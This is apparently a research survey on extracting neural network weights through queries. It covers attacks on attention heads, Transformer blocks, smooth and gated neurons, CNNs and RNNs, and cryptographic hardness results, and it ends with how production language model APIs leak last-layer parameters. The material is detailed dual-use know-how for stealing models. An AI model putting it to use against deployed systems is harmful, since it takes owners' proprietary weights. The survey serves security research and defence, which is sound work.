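The learner knows everything here except the value of σ, so it can solve for that value. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so its value determines uᵀWq, which gives a linear equation for the column Wq. With d linearly independent choices of u for each of the d unit vectors q, the learner recovers all of W.

When d = 1, v = 2 and W = 0.5, the one-token query 1 returns 2, which is v. With q = 1 and u = 1, the two tokens are 2 and 1, and the output is 3.245. The weight of the first token is (3.245 − 2)/2 = 0.6225. Inverting the sigmoid gives ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5, which is W.

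The proof needs only that v is not zero, since otherwise the output is always zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer also has one weight matrix and one kind of nonlinearity, but three of its neurons can form a bump so narrow that no feasible search finds it. A sigmoid has no flat regions where the output would stop depending on a weight, so every query with u·v ≠ 0 gives a usable equation.

For a width of 4,096, d² is about 17 million. Real heads take fewer queries to recover, because W is the product of two narrow matrices and its rank r is often only about 128. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a number of queries proportional to rd is then enough. They choose both u and q at random, so that each answer gives one random measurement of W. Among the matrices that fit all the measurements, they then pick the one with the smallest sum of singular values.

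Inverting the sigmoid magnifies errors in the answers when the weight is close to 0 or 1. If the score difference is 20, the weight is about 0.999999998. Rounding this to six digits gives 1, which no finite score difference produces. The learner can avoid this by shrinking the tokens until every score difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the inversion magnifies errors at most fivefold. The proof still requires very accurate answers. If d = 100, the size of W (the root of its summed squares) is at most 10, and the nonzero entries of v are at least 0.1, it requires answers correct to about 10^−9 to find W to within 0.01.

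The method also works, under stronger assumptions about v, if the learner sees only whether the head's output is positive. The learner lengthens one of the two vectors and shortens the other, keeping the score difference fixed. The sign of the output then flips exactly once, and a binary search for the flip gives the weight.

In a Transformer, a feed-forward network processes the output of attention. If that network uses ReLU and has no biases, the learner can cancel its nonlinearity. Negating every token leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two tokens together, but it flips the sign of attention's output. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for −X from the output for X leaves a plain attention head. One-token queries bypass attention and give direct access to the feed-forward network, but the learner needs a separate method for ReLU networks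 to recover it.

### Several heads

Transformers run several heads in parallel and add their outputs, which makes some weights impossible to recover. Two heads with the same W compute the same attention weights. If one has v = 2 and the other v = 3, the output depends only on the sum, 5, so heads with v = 1 and v = 4 would compute the same function. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that the weights of several heads are not identifiable in general. They restored identifiability by assuming that the heads use mutually orthogonal subspaces, so that each responds to its own directions in the input. A learner who knows these directions can then recover the heads one at a time.

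Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. They merge heads that share the same W by adding their v's, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. The outputs on three-token sequences determine the remaining heads, apart from their order. General position excludes heads that share the same W, so almost every choice of W's and v's is identifiable.

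The owner stores W as a query matrix and a key matrix whose product is W, and these two matrices cannot be uniquely determined from the model's inputs and outputs. Doubling one and halving the other leaves W unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix inserted between the two can be cancelled by its inverse. Henry (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention*, describes these ambiguities as continuous families of weights with the same input-output map. Attacks on attention therefore aim to recover the products, because the function depends only on them.

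To separate the heads, Kim and Kim repeat a token. Suppose d = 1, one head has W = 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) and v = 3, and the other has W = 0 and v = 1. The attacker submits the token 2 followed by m copies of the token 1. The first head gives the token 2 twice the weight of each copy, so its weight is 2/(m + 2). The second head treats all tokens alike, so the weight is 1/(m + 1). For m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the outputs are 6.5, 5.83, 5.45 and 5.2. The token 1 alone gives 4, and subtracting this leaves 2.5, 1.83, 1.45 and 1.2. These numbers follow the formula

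6/(m + 2) + 1/(m + 1) = (7m + 8)/(m² + 3m + 2).

The attacker doesn't know the coefficients 7, 8, 3 and 2, but can find them by solving the four linear equations that the four values give. The denominator is zero at m = −2 and m = −1, so the ratios are 2 and 1, and their logarithms are the two W's. Splitting the fraction into partial fractions gives the numerators 6 and 1, and dividing each by its ratio gives the two v's.

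With H heads, the attacker needs 2H values of m. When d is larger than 1, each pair of directions u and q gives an unordered list of scores, and the attacker must work out which scores belong to the same head. Each head's score for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its scores for u₁ and u₂. Suppose u₁ gives the scores 0.2 and 0.5, u₂ gives 0.1 and 0.9, and u₁ + u₂ gives 0.6 and 1.1. Only 0.5 + 0.1 and 0.2 + 0.9 produce those sums, so 0.5 and 0.1 belong to one head, and 0.2 and 0.9 belong to the other. The whole attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries.

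Kim and Kim tested the attack on random heads. When the outputs had 180 digits, every attack succeeded, including those on models with 128-dimensional tokens, eight heads and 132,096 parameters, which took 524,273 queries each. Rounding only the outputs to 64-bit numbers made the attack fail on nearly all models except the smallest, which had two heads, three-dimensional tokens and 24 parameters. It recovered the parameters to within 0.01 in 99 of 100 of these models, but in only one of 100 with four heads and in none with eight. The step most sensitive to rounding is finding where the denominator is zero. If two heads have nearly equal ratios, a tiny error in the outputs moves these points a long way. Across models and trials, the factor by which the attack magnified output errors varied by more than eight orders of magnitude.

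The theorem also extends to Transformers with a feed-forward ReLU network behind the heads, without assuming a separate method for learning that network. Under further conditions, the algorithm returns a Transformer that matches the target on every input. If the target has m feed-forward neurons, the returned Transformer has at most 2m + 2. The theorem guarantees a finite number of queries but gives no polynomial bound.

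### A complete Transformer block

The layers of a language model are blocks that contain more than attention and a feed-forward network. Each block usually normalises the tokens before each of these two parts, and adds each part's input back to its output. If N denotes normalisation, A attention and G the feed-forward network, a block computes

z = q + A(N(X)), output = z + G(N(z)),

where N acts on each token separately and q is again the last token. The normalisation here, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. An attacker sees only the final sum. The input to G depends on the unknown heads, and the output of A reaches the attacker only after passing through G.

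Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, found inputs that separate the parts. They first recover a matrix M, the sum of all the heads' value matrices. Each head has a value matrix instead of a vector v because the output is now a vector. If the last token is zero, every score is zero, so each head weights all tokens equally. The attacker therefore submits some copies of a token p, with zeros for the rest, which makes z a multiple of N(p)M. Including more copies of p lengthens z, but normalisation removes most of this change in length before z reaches G, so G's contribution stays almost constant. N(p)M is the part of the output that grows in proportion to the share of copies.

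Once M is known, the attacker can use one-token queries to get input-output pairs for the feed-forward network G, even though the individual heads are still unknown. Every head gives a lone token a weight of 1, so the attacker can compute z = x + N(x)M and subtract it from the output. This leaves G(N(z)), and the attacker also knows N(z).

After recovering G, the attacker works back from the block's outputs to the heads. Negating all tokens negates z, so the outputs for X and −X give two sets of equations for the same unknown vector. Solving them numerically gives z, and subtracting the last token from z gives the attention output. To separate the heads, the attacker surrounds q with pairs of tokens q + au and q − au and measures how the attention output changes as q moves. Each head contributes along its own fixed direction, and only the strength of its contribution varies, so comparing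 the changes at several values of q isolates these directions. This avoids the unstable search for zeros of a denominator. The attacker then makes queries with two tokens, as in the attack on a single head, and inverts a hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled sigmoid. Finally, the attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together to fit the block's outputs.

Zheng and colleagues attacked blocks with two kinds of feed-forward network, ReLU with biases and SwiGLU, a gated design without biases. The largest blocks had 256-dimensional tokens, eight heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons. The SwiGLU block had 1,049,088 parameters, and the attack on it used 268,088 queries in most number formats, or about 0.26 per parameter. The ReLU block had 788,224 parameters, and the attack used 0.47 queries per parameter. These ratios are below one because each query returns a vector of 256 numbers. The attack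 received about 65 numbers per parameter for SwiGLU and 120 for ReLU.

### Recovery under low-precision arithmetic

The attacks on ReLU networks rely on 64-bit outputs, but large models often run in 16-bit formats. BF16, one such format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a small step in the input would raise an output from 1 to 1.001, the model still returns 1. An attacker who measures slopes with tiny steps would therefore get zero almost everywhere, and computing with more digits afterwards can't recover the digits lost to rounding.

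Zheng and colleagues recover a ReLU feed-forward network without using tiny steps. They sample inputs across the network's whole input range and train a network with twice as many neurons to reproduce the outputs. The extra neurons make it less likely that training misses one of the target's boundaries. The attack then merges neurons that share a boundary, keeps as many as the target has, and determines on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. As in Daniely and Granot's algorithm, a reversed neuron leaves a linear term, and the attack uses this term to identify which neurons to flip.

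They ran the targets in four number formats. The table gives the largest relative errors for the ReLU block with 788,224 parameters.

| Target's arithmetic | Worst feed-forward neuron | Worst attention head | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.2 × 10^−14 | 3.2 × 10^−15 | 1.8 × 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | 2.7 × 10^−6 | 7.3 × 10^−7 | 4.6 × 10^−7 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.66% |

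All 72 attacks on blocks of different sizes succeeded. The largest output error was 2.2 × 10^−15 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.82% in BF16. Part of the BF16 error arises because the target rounds at every step while the copy ran in 64-bit arithmetic, so even a copy with perfect weights would produce slightly different outputs.

This is exact recovery in the usual experimental sense in 64-bit arithmetic, but only a close approximation in BF16. Neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by less than 1%, so a 3% error in a neuron's weights is too large to reveal the stored values. Low precision thus protects the last digits of the weights, but it did not protect the function in these experiments.

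### What the Transformer attacks assume

A language model stacks dozens of blocks, so the attacker would also have to separate one block from the next. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for multi-layer Transformers that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. It handles normalisation, residual connections, SwiGLU networks and rotary positional encodings, which rotate vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on the token's position. The method scales the inputs to separate the layers and then reconstructs how they interact. It needs more information than the attack on one block, because the interface must return the final vector for every token, not just the last one. The experiments used 128-bit arithmetic on small models.

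Both attacks assume the attacker can submit any real vectors as tokens, including zero and multiples of other tokens, whereas someone typing text into a language model can only choose from a fixed vocabulary. They also assume that the attacker receives whole vectors as outputs and knows the architecture. The attack on one block also requires that the model have no positional encoding, so that copies of a token are interchangeable.

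Both sets of experiments used random weights. Training could make heads more alike or leave neurons that rarely switch, and either would make the equations less stable. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did recover weights from two trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, with about one dollar's worth of queries. The sum of the absolute differences from the true weights was between 10^−4 and 10^−2. However, the attacker saw much more than the model's outputs, because the privacy-preserving protocol reveals intermediate activations in shuffled order, and the attack works by undoing the shuffle.

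### Smooth neurons

Transformers often use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is close to ReLU when z is far from zero, with values of 9.9995 at z = 10 and −0.0005 at z = −10. Near zero it bends gradually, so a smooth neuron has no critical point where the slope jumps.

Instead of the jump, an attacker can look for a narrow zone between two almost linear regions. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) use this to recover weights and biases for a broad class of activation functions, including GELU, SiLU, SELU and the sigmoid, which all become almost linear outside a narrow range. Higher derivatives are close to zero in the linear regions and noticeably different from zero in the zone between them, so the attacker can use them to find where a neuron bends.

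Another replacement is curvature, which an attacker can measure without finding the zone first. The Hessian of a neuron φ(w·x + b), its matrix of second derivatives, is φ″(w·x + b) times wwᵀ. For w = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix wwᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which determine w up to its sign. The Hessian of a layer's output is a weighted sum of such matrices, one for each neuron. The weights differ between outputs, so an attacker who collects several Hessians can look for the wwᵀ matrices they share.

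Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, tried this on small vision Transformers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 8,193 queries to measure 16 Hessians of one feed-forward layer. The average cosine between the recovered and true weight directions was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, or angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, which is well short of exact recovery. The attacker could feed vectors straight into the layer and read its output, which an ordinary image classifier does not allow.

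They then held the recovered directions fixed, trained the layer's remaining weights on further queries, and replaced the original layer in the classifier with the copy. The modified classifier chose the same class as the original for more than 92% of images. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, so this figure measures only the copy of that one layer.

Rounding or adding noise to the outputs protects against this attack only if the attacker keeps the same step size. The attacker estimates a second derivative by dividing a difference of outputs by the square of the step. An error of 0.0001 in that difference becomes an error of 1 in the estimate when the step is 0.01, but only 0.01 when the step is 0.1. When Hasan and Vassilev adjusted the step, the average cosine returned to 0.919 with rounded outputs and 0.908 with noisy ones.

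### PReLU and gated neurons

PReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope a instead of replacing them with zero. It still has a jump in slope at zero, from a to 1, so the attacker can look for the same critical points. The formula

PReLU(z) = a·z + (1 − a)·ReLU(z)

shows that each neuron is a ReLU neuron plus a linear term. The jump gives the direction of the weights, and the linear terms contain the information about a. If a can be any positive number, the neuron's sign is no longer identifiable. A neuron with a = 0.25 computes the same function as one with a = 4, reversed inputs and an output multiplied by −0.25. An attacker may then choose either sign. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, extend parameter recovery beyond ReLU and also consider interfaces that return only labels.

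A SwiGLU neuron applies SiLU to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another, giving SiLU(g·x)(u·x). Zheng and colleagues build on a method by Shi and Fu that uses the outputs at x and −x. Suppose g·x = 2 and u·x = 3. The neuron's value is about 5.285 at x and 0.715 at −x. Half the sum is 3, which is exactly (g·x)(u·x)/2, an expression that no longer involves SiLU. Half the difference is 2.285, and this part contains the curvature that reveals g. The Hessians of this part are combinations of two fixed matrices for each neuron, ggᵀ and guᵀ + ugᵀ. The attacker searches the space of all such combinations for matrices of the form wwᵀ. Under suitable conditions, every such matrix has a w that points along some neuron's g.

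Half the difference is the same for g and −g, but half the sum changes sign, so the attacker can use half the sum to tell which is correct. The attacker can't separate the size of u from the size of the neuron's output weights, because the output depends only on their product. Shi and Fu applied the method to isolated gated layers in several number formats, including BF16. Second differences amplify rounding errors, so Zheng and colleagues instead fit a wider gated network to the answers and compute the Hessians from its weights. The successful attack on the block with 1,049,088 parameters used this version.

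### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at many places in the input. Each placement acts as a ReLU neuron whose weights are zero outside the patch it covers. Convolution is often followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. This adds another kind of critical point, where the two largest values in a window tie and the one that is kept switches.

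Suppose the input has four numbers and the kernel is (2, −1). Its three placements have weights (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1). The change in slope is proportional to (2, −1, 0, 0) at an input where the first placement switches on, and to (2, −3, 1, 0), the difference between the first two placements, at an input where those two tie for the maximum. Either vector determines the kernel up to scale. In a fully connected layer, all four entries would normally be nonzero.

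The positions of the zeros therefore reveal the architecture as well as the weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. In the example, two adjacent nonzero entries show that the kernel has width two, and the shift from one pattern to the next shows that it moves one place at a time. Comparing the values reveals how many different kernels the layer has, and the pairs of placements that tie show which placements share a pooling window. The method recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, including those used in earlier attacks on convolutional networks, and needed only a few additional queries. It works whether the attacker sees numerical outputs or only labels, because both kinds of attack produce the same vectors. Keeping the architecture secret does little to protect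 a convolutional network whose weights an attacker can recover.

Average pooling is simpler because it is linear and creates no ties. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) used only output labels to attack networks with average pooling, by writing each convolution as an ordinary weight matrix with repeated entries. Other attacks have since used labels to handle max pooling, and numerical outputs to handle deeper convolutional networks.

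Recurrent networks reuse their weights over time instead of across an image. At each step t, the network combines a new input xₜ with its previous state hₜ₋₁, for example as

hₜ = ReLU(Uxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b).

Recurrent ReLU networks still have changes of slope. If the initial state is zero, a one-step sequence passes through an ordinary hidden layer with weights U and biases b. A two-step sequence passes through two layers, and the second also contains V. Longer sequences add layers but no new weights, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with depth as it does in a feed-forward network. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends functionally equivalent extraction to these networks, including when the interface returns only labels.

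## Why can trained networks be recovered if some networks cannot be learned?

Under a cryptographic assumption, every efficient learner with value queries fails on some deep networks, but attacks can still succeed on others. Running an attack on one of the hard networks shows where it goes wrong.

### The attack on a keyed network

Chen and colleagues build their hard networks with the Daniely–Vardi lift. The lift rounds real inputs to bits, feeds the bits to a pseudorandom function f, and subtracts a penalty where the rounding is unreliable. Suppose the lifted network F has two inputs, the width δ is 0.1, and the secret key gives f(1, 0) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 0.

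An attacker searches for critical points along the line z₁ = 0.7, moving z₂ from −1 to 1. The output is 1 until z₂ = −0.2, then falls to 0 by z₂ = −0.1 and stays at 0. The attacker finds two critical points, where the slope in the z₂ direction changes by −10 and then by +10. Both come from the penalty, and every key with the same two values of f produces them. The attacker has learned two output bits, which it could also have learned from two bit queries.

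The neurons inside f also switch along this line, but only between z₂ = −0.1 and 0.1, where the rounded input rises from 0 to 1. The penalty is 1 throughout that interval, so the output is 0 and doesn't reveal their critical points. The same is true everywhere in the input space, because wherever F is positive, every input is more than δ from zero and f receives exact bits that a small step can't change.

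The attack therefore stops after the first layer. The attacker may already know that layer, because it doesn't depend on the key. To recover a neuron in the next layer, the attacker has to change that layer's inputs slightly and watch the output. Ordinary trained networks usually leave some directions for such changes, even in deep layers, but this network leaves none. The exact algorithm of Daniely and Granot also fails, because it assumes that a small change in a first-layer output always affects the final output, which is false wherever the final ReLU is off.

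The weights inside f are not identifiable, since any other weights that give the same bits, with outputs of at most 1, would leave F unchanged. The attacker can't recover an equivalent network either, because any such network would predict the pseudorandom function.

An attack recovered the key from the natural implementation of AES-128 with 512 pairs of real-number queries because that implementation has no way to hide the values between 0 and 1. The network has about 164,000 neurons in the S-boxes of its ten rounds, so size does not explain why some networks can be recovered and others cannot be learned.

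Ciphers use diffusion to resist attacks based on small input changes. Flipping one bit of an AES plaintext, the smallest change an attacker can make, changes about half of the 128 ciphertext bits in a pattern that depends on the key. Predictions about how a difference spreads become less reliable with every round. In a ReLU network, halving a small step halves its effect, and the effect is exactly predictable until some neuron switches. An attacker can therefore cancel the effect of every neuron except the one at its boundary. The lifted network has no slope to measure within a region, and it resembles a cipher between regions because changing the sign of one input changes the output about half the time.

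### Are the hard networks rare?

*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) uses smoothed analysis to test whether a little random noise on the weights makes hard networks easy to learn. An adversary chooses the weights, Gaussian noise perturbs all of them, and the learner only has to handle the perturbed network. The paper proves that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, networks with three hidden layers (counting a ReLU on the output as one) remain hard to learn from random examples with Gaussian inputs. Under that assumption, hard networks are not just isolated points in weight space.

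The proof gives the important neurons a margin. On all but a small share of inputs, either all their weighted sums are at most −1 or at least one is 2 or more. The noise moves each sum by at most 1/2, so a neuron that should be off stays off and outputs exactly zero however the noise changes its weights. The same theorem implies hardness for networks whose weight matrices are far from degenerate. For networks with one hidden layer, however, Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan found an efficient algorithm in 2021 for noisy weights and Gaussian inputs.

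Hard networks therefore fill small regions of weight space, though these regions may be a tiny fraction of that space. For example, if each of 1,000 weights can take any value in an interval of length 1, a region 0.01 wide in every direction makes up 10^−2000 of the volume.

This theorem covers only random examples. A learner who could choose the inputs could nearly determine the secret in these networks, which is the seed of a local generator. With the XOR-majority candidate, the learner can move one of the XORed positions through the seed while holding the other chosen positions fixed. The output then changes exactly when the seed bit at the moving position changes, so about n queries narrow an n-bit seed to two possibilities.

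Whether networks with entirely random weights can be learned depends on whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the weights. Daniely and Vardi showed in 2020 that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even if their weights come from a natural random distribution, assuming that it is hard to refute random logical formulas. In their setting, an adversary sees the weights before choosing the distribution of the examples. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) instead fixed an arbitrary input distribution on a sphere and then drew the weights from the Xavier distribution, a standard way of initialising networks.

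Most such networks of constant depth are close to a low-degree polynomial, which ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network can learn. For any fixed error, learning takes time polynomial in the size of the network, but the guarantee has no practical use because the exponent in the proof is about 10^24 for two hidden layers and an average error of 0.1. The result also does not cover random networks whose depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. Earlier work had shown that statistical-query methods fail on those networks.

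Both results on random weights concern approximate learning from random examples. They support the idea that hard networks are rare when the inputs do not depend on the weights. An attacker who can query the network does choose inputs to suit the weights, but to learn the network rather than to prevent learning, as the 2020 adversary did.

### Does training avoid them?

Trained weights are not random, so the rarity of hard networks among random ones doesn't show that they are rare among trained ones. Training can also fail to find functions that a network is able to compute, such as parities. Gradient descent does not find the secret set of a parity from examples, although linear algebra does. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that the part of the gradient pointing towards the right set is exponentially small, so the randomness of the examples obscures it. Different parities are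 also uncorrelated, so there is no partial solution to improve on.

That argument requires a secret set. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that standard training also fails on a fixed parity, such as the parity of all the inputs, even with only a moderate number of inputs. It studies this failure in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Training can be hard even when there are no bad local minima for it to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These networks can compute parity, but every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum. The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the error is almost flat. For the parity of n inputs, the error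 near a half-learned solution falls no faster than roughly the (n/2)th power of the step. With 100 inputs, a step of 0.1 would reduce it by about 10^−50. Furman and colleagues conclude that practical problems must have some property that lets training avoid such points, but they do not identify it, and their theorems do not cover ReLU networks.

A more general reason is that training on examples is itself an efficient learning method, so it can't produce an accurate network from examples of a pseudorandom function. If it did, the function would not be pseudorandom. Ordinary training therefore can't teach a network a secure cipher, which is consistent with the failed attempts to train one to compute AES. This argument applies only to training on input-output pairs alone. An owner could supply the intermediate values of each round and train the steps separately, or write the weights by hand.

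Some attackers use the regularity of trained weights directly. The attack in *Sequencing the Neurome* (Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues, 2024) trains a group of copies on the target's outputs, generates new queries on which the copies' outputs differ most, and repeats. It doesn't search for critical points. The attacker must know the architecture and assume a standard initialisation, but doesn't need to know the training data. The largest target, with one hidden layer and about 1.6 million weights, took 5.5 million queries. The deepest, with five hidden layers, took 3.3 million. In both, every recovered weight was within about 0.0001 of the true one. The method also worked when Goldfeder and colleagues changed the optimiser, the dataset or the length of training.

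The tested networks used leaky ReLU neurons to avoid neurons that stay off, one of the main obstacles to recovery. Even so, the attack often failed on networks that narrowed too quickly or that narrowed and then widened. In the 19-layer networks of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, some neurons almost never switched, even after training. A network that does not compute cryptographic functions is easier to imitate, but an attacker is not guaranteed to find every weight.

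### General position and exact answers

Exact-recovery theorems assume general position, and the lifted network depends on coincidences. With δ = 0.1, its rounding function is

5·ReLU(t + 0.1) − 5·ReLU(t − 0.1).

Above t = 0.1 the two slopes cancel, so the value stays at 1. If noise changes the second 5 to 4.99, the value becomes 1.009 at t = 1 and 2.009 at t = 101. The function f then receives numbers that are not bits, at inputs where the penalty would be zero without noise. The noise also changes the penalty, so some of these inputs may still give no visible output, but the guarantee that real-valued queries reveal nothing extra no longer holds.

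General position only partly explains why trained networks can be recovered. Neurons that are off by a margin stay off after a small perturbation, as in the smoothed theorem of Daniely and colleagues. A designer might use such neurons instead of exact cancellation to build a keyed network that withstands both noise and queries, though the theorem covers only random examples.

Noise also does not remove hard cases from the related problem of exact verification, which means deciding whether a network's output can ever exceed a given bound. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact method can run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network with one hidden layer. The proof encodes a logical formula so that every clause adds to the network's maximum output. If many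 clauses must remain unsatisfied, the maximum falls by more than the noise can offset.

The last explanation is that real-valued answers reveal more than bits do. This is true of the natural AES network, which returned key-dependent values between bits, but not of the lifted network, where the answer to any real-valued query can be computed from one query on bits. Even the lifted network would leak if its owner added 0.001·(w·z) to the output for a secret vector w, because the slopes in previously flat regions would directly reveal w, however secure f was.

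In all these cases, an attacker recovers a neuron by finding inputs at which the neuron switches on or off and the switch changes the network's output. Most neurons in ordinarily trained networks have such inputs, although they become scarce in deep networks. The lift removes these inputs for every neuron that depends on the key.

### The depth gap for value queries

With Gaussian inputs, an efficient algorithm can approximate every network with one hidden layer from value queries. Under the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this for every network with six hidden layers. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Naor and Reingold built a pseudorandom function from majority circuits of depth five, assuming that it is hard to factor certain products of two primes. The lift adds two layers,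 so this assumption gives the same hardness result for seven hidden layers.

The algorithms for intermediate depths are limited. Daniely and Granot's algorithm covers only some networks with two hidden layers, and the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes time exponential in the size of the network. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) recovers the weights of a restricted class of networks with two or more hidden layers, whose neurons raise their weighted sums to a fixed even power instead of applying ReLU. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed depth and power, but the number of queries grows as the width raised to roughly the square of the depth. Such a network computes a polynomial of fixed degree, so it has no flat regions where a neuron could go undetected.

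Proving hardness for fewer than six layers with the same lift requires a shallower pseudorandom function. Extending the algorithms is also difficult, because an efficient learner for every network with five hidden layers would rule out pseudorandom functions of depth three. Anyone could lift a proposed function of that depth, run the learner on it and predict its outputs. Whether such functions exist has been an open question since the early 1990s.

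The question is also connected to why it is hard to prove that some functions need large circuits. Razborov and Rudich observed that most such proofs yield an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. If small depth-three circuits can compute a pseudorandom function, no such test can exist for those circuits. But proving that they cannot compute one would not give an attacker an algorithm for learning networks with five hidden layers.

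For random examples the gap is narrower, since networks with two hidden layers are already hard to learn if the learning with rounding problem is hard. For networks with one hidden layer, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) addresses the case where all output weights are positive. Chen and colleagues listed this case as open in 2022, when the best known algorithm needed more than polynomial time.

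### Features that might resist recovery

An owner who wants a network to resist extraction could use several of the features that have stopped attacks. These features block different things, and the evidence for them differs.

| Feature | Owner's exact weights | Equivalent function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed part with a penalty | Blocked in the keyed part | Blocked | Proved for exact arithmetic, under a cryptographic assumption |
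| Neurons that never switch | Blocked | Not blocked | Proved |
| Neurons that switch very rarely | Blocked for current methods | Blocked for current methods | Observed in deep trained networks; proved only for specially built ones |
| Discrete inputs only | Often blocked | Blocks searches for critical points | Proved hard for keyed functions; conjecture for trained networks |
| Coarse arithmetic | Last digits blocked | Close copies still possible | Observed |
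| Non-identifiable layers | Blocked | Not blocked | Proved |

Neurons that rarely switch give the least certain protection. The proof that no attacker can find them efficiently covers only hand-built networks such as the bumps. For trained networks, the evidence is only that random inputs seldom switch these neurons, and a better search might find inputs that do.

Restricting inputs to bits or a fixed vocabulary rules out the small input changes that most attacks depend on. It can also make it impossible to determine the weights from the network's outputs. On two bits, for example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) both compute AND, although neither is a rescaling of the other. But discrete inputs alone don't make a function hard to learn from queries. Parity and learning with rounding both have discrete inputs, and both can be learned easily this way. No theorem shows that discrete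 inputs prevent an attacker from making an equivalent copy of an ordinary trained network.

Zheng and colleagues closely copied a 16-bit Transformer block despite its coarse arithmetic. Kim and Kim overcame the problem of non-identifiable attention heads by merging them.

Only the keyed part comes with a proof that an efficient attacker can't obtain an equivalent function, and that proof may protect little of value. Suppose an owner adds a small keyed term to a trained network g, with a key chosen independently of g, and outputs g(z) + 0.01·F(z). An equivalent copy would break the pseudorandom function, because anyone who knew g could subtract it and multiply the rest by 100 to get F. But if δ is small, F is constant around most inputs, so the slopes there are the same as g's. An attack that works on g can still recover g's weights from those slopes, and a copy without F is wrong by at most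 0.01.

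## How much of a deployed language model can queries recover?

In the attacks on Transformer blocks, the attacker submits real vectors of their choice and reads whole vectors back. A commercial language model accepts only text, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). It computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, and samples the next token from those probabilities. The user often sees only the sampled tokens.

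In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) listed token inputs among the reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks do not work on production models, since an attacker cannot change tokens in small steps. Production models also contain attention and normalisation, return numbers with limited precision, and have far more weights. Many owners also keep the architecture secret.

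A model's size alone sets a minimum number of output tokens needed to recover its weights. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a trillion 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits. If the weights could take any values and each combination gave a different function, an attacker who saw only text would need nearly a trillion output tokens to determine them.

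### What the interfaces return

In late November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* listed an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It also listed logit bias, which lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit. But the company warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so the page does not show whether OpenAI's strongest models offer either option.

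Anthropic's developer reference lists neither log-probabilities nor logit bias. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic also rejects any change to the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical commercial interface as returning only the log-probability of each output token and offering no logit bias. OpenAI documents more access than this, and Anthropic documents less.

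### The last layer of a production model

Early in 2024, when interfaces returned more information, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several production models exactly, up to a linear transformation. Their attack starts from the output of the model's last layer, which produces logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector is the model's width, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. The logit vectors therefore lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

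Suppose the width is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The logits are then

(1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (−1, 3, 2, −5).

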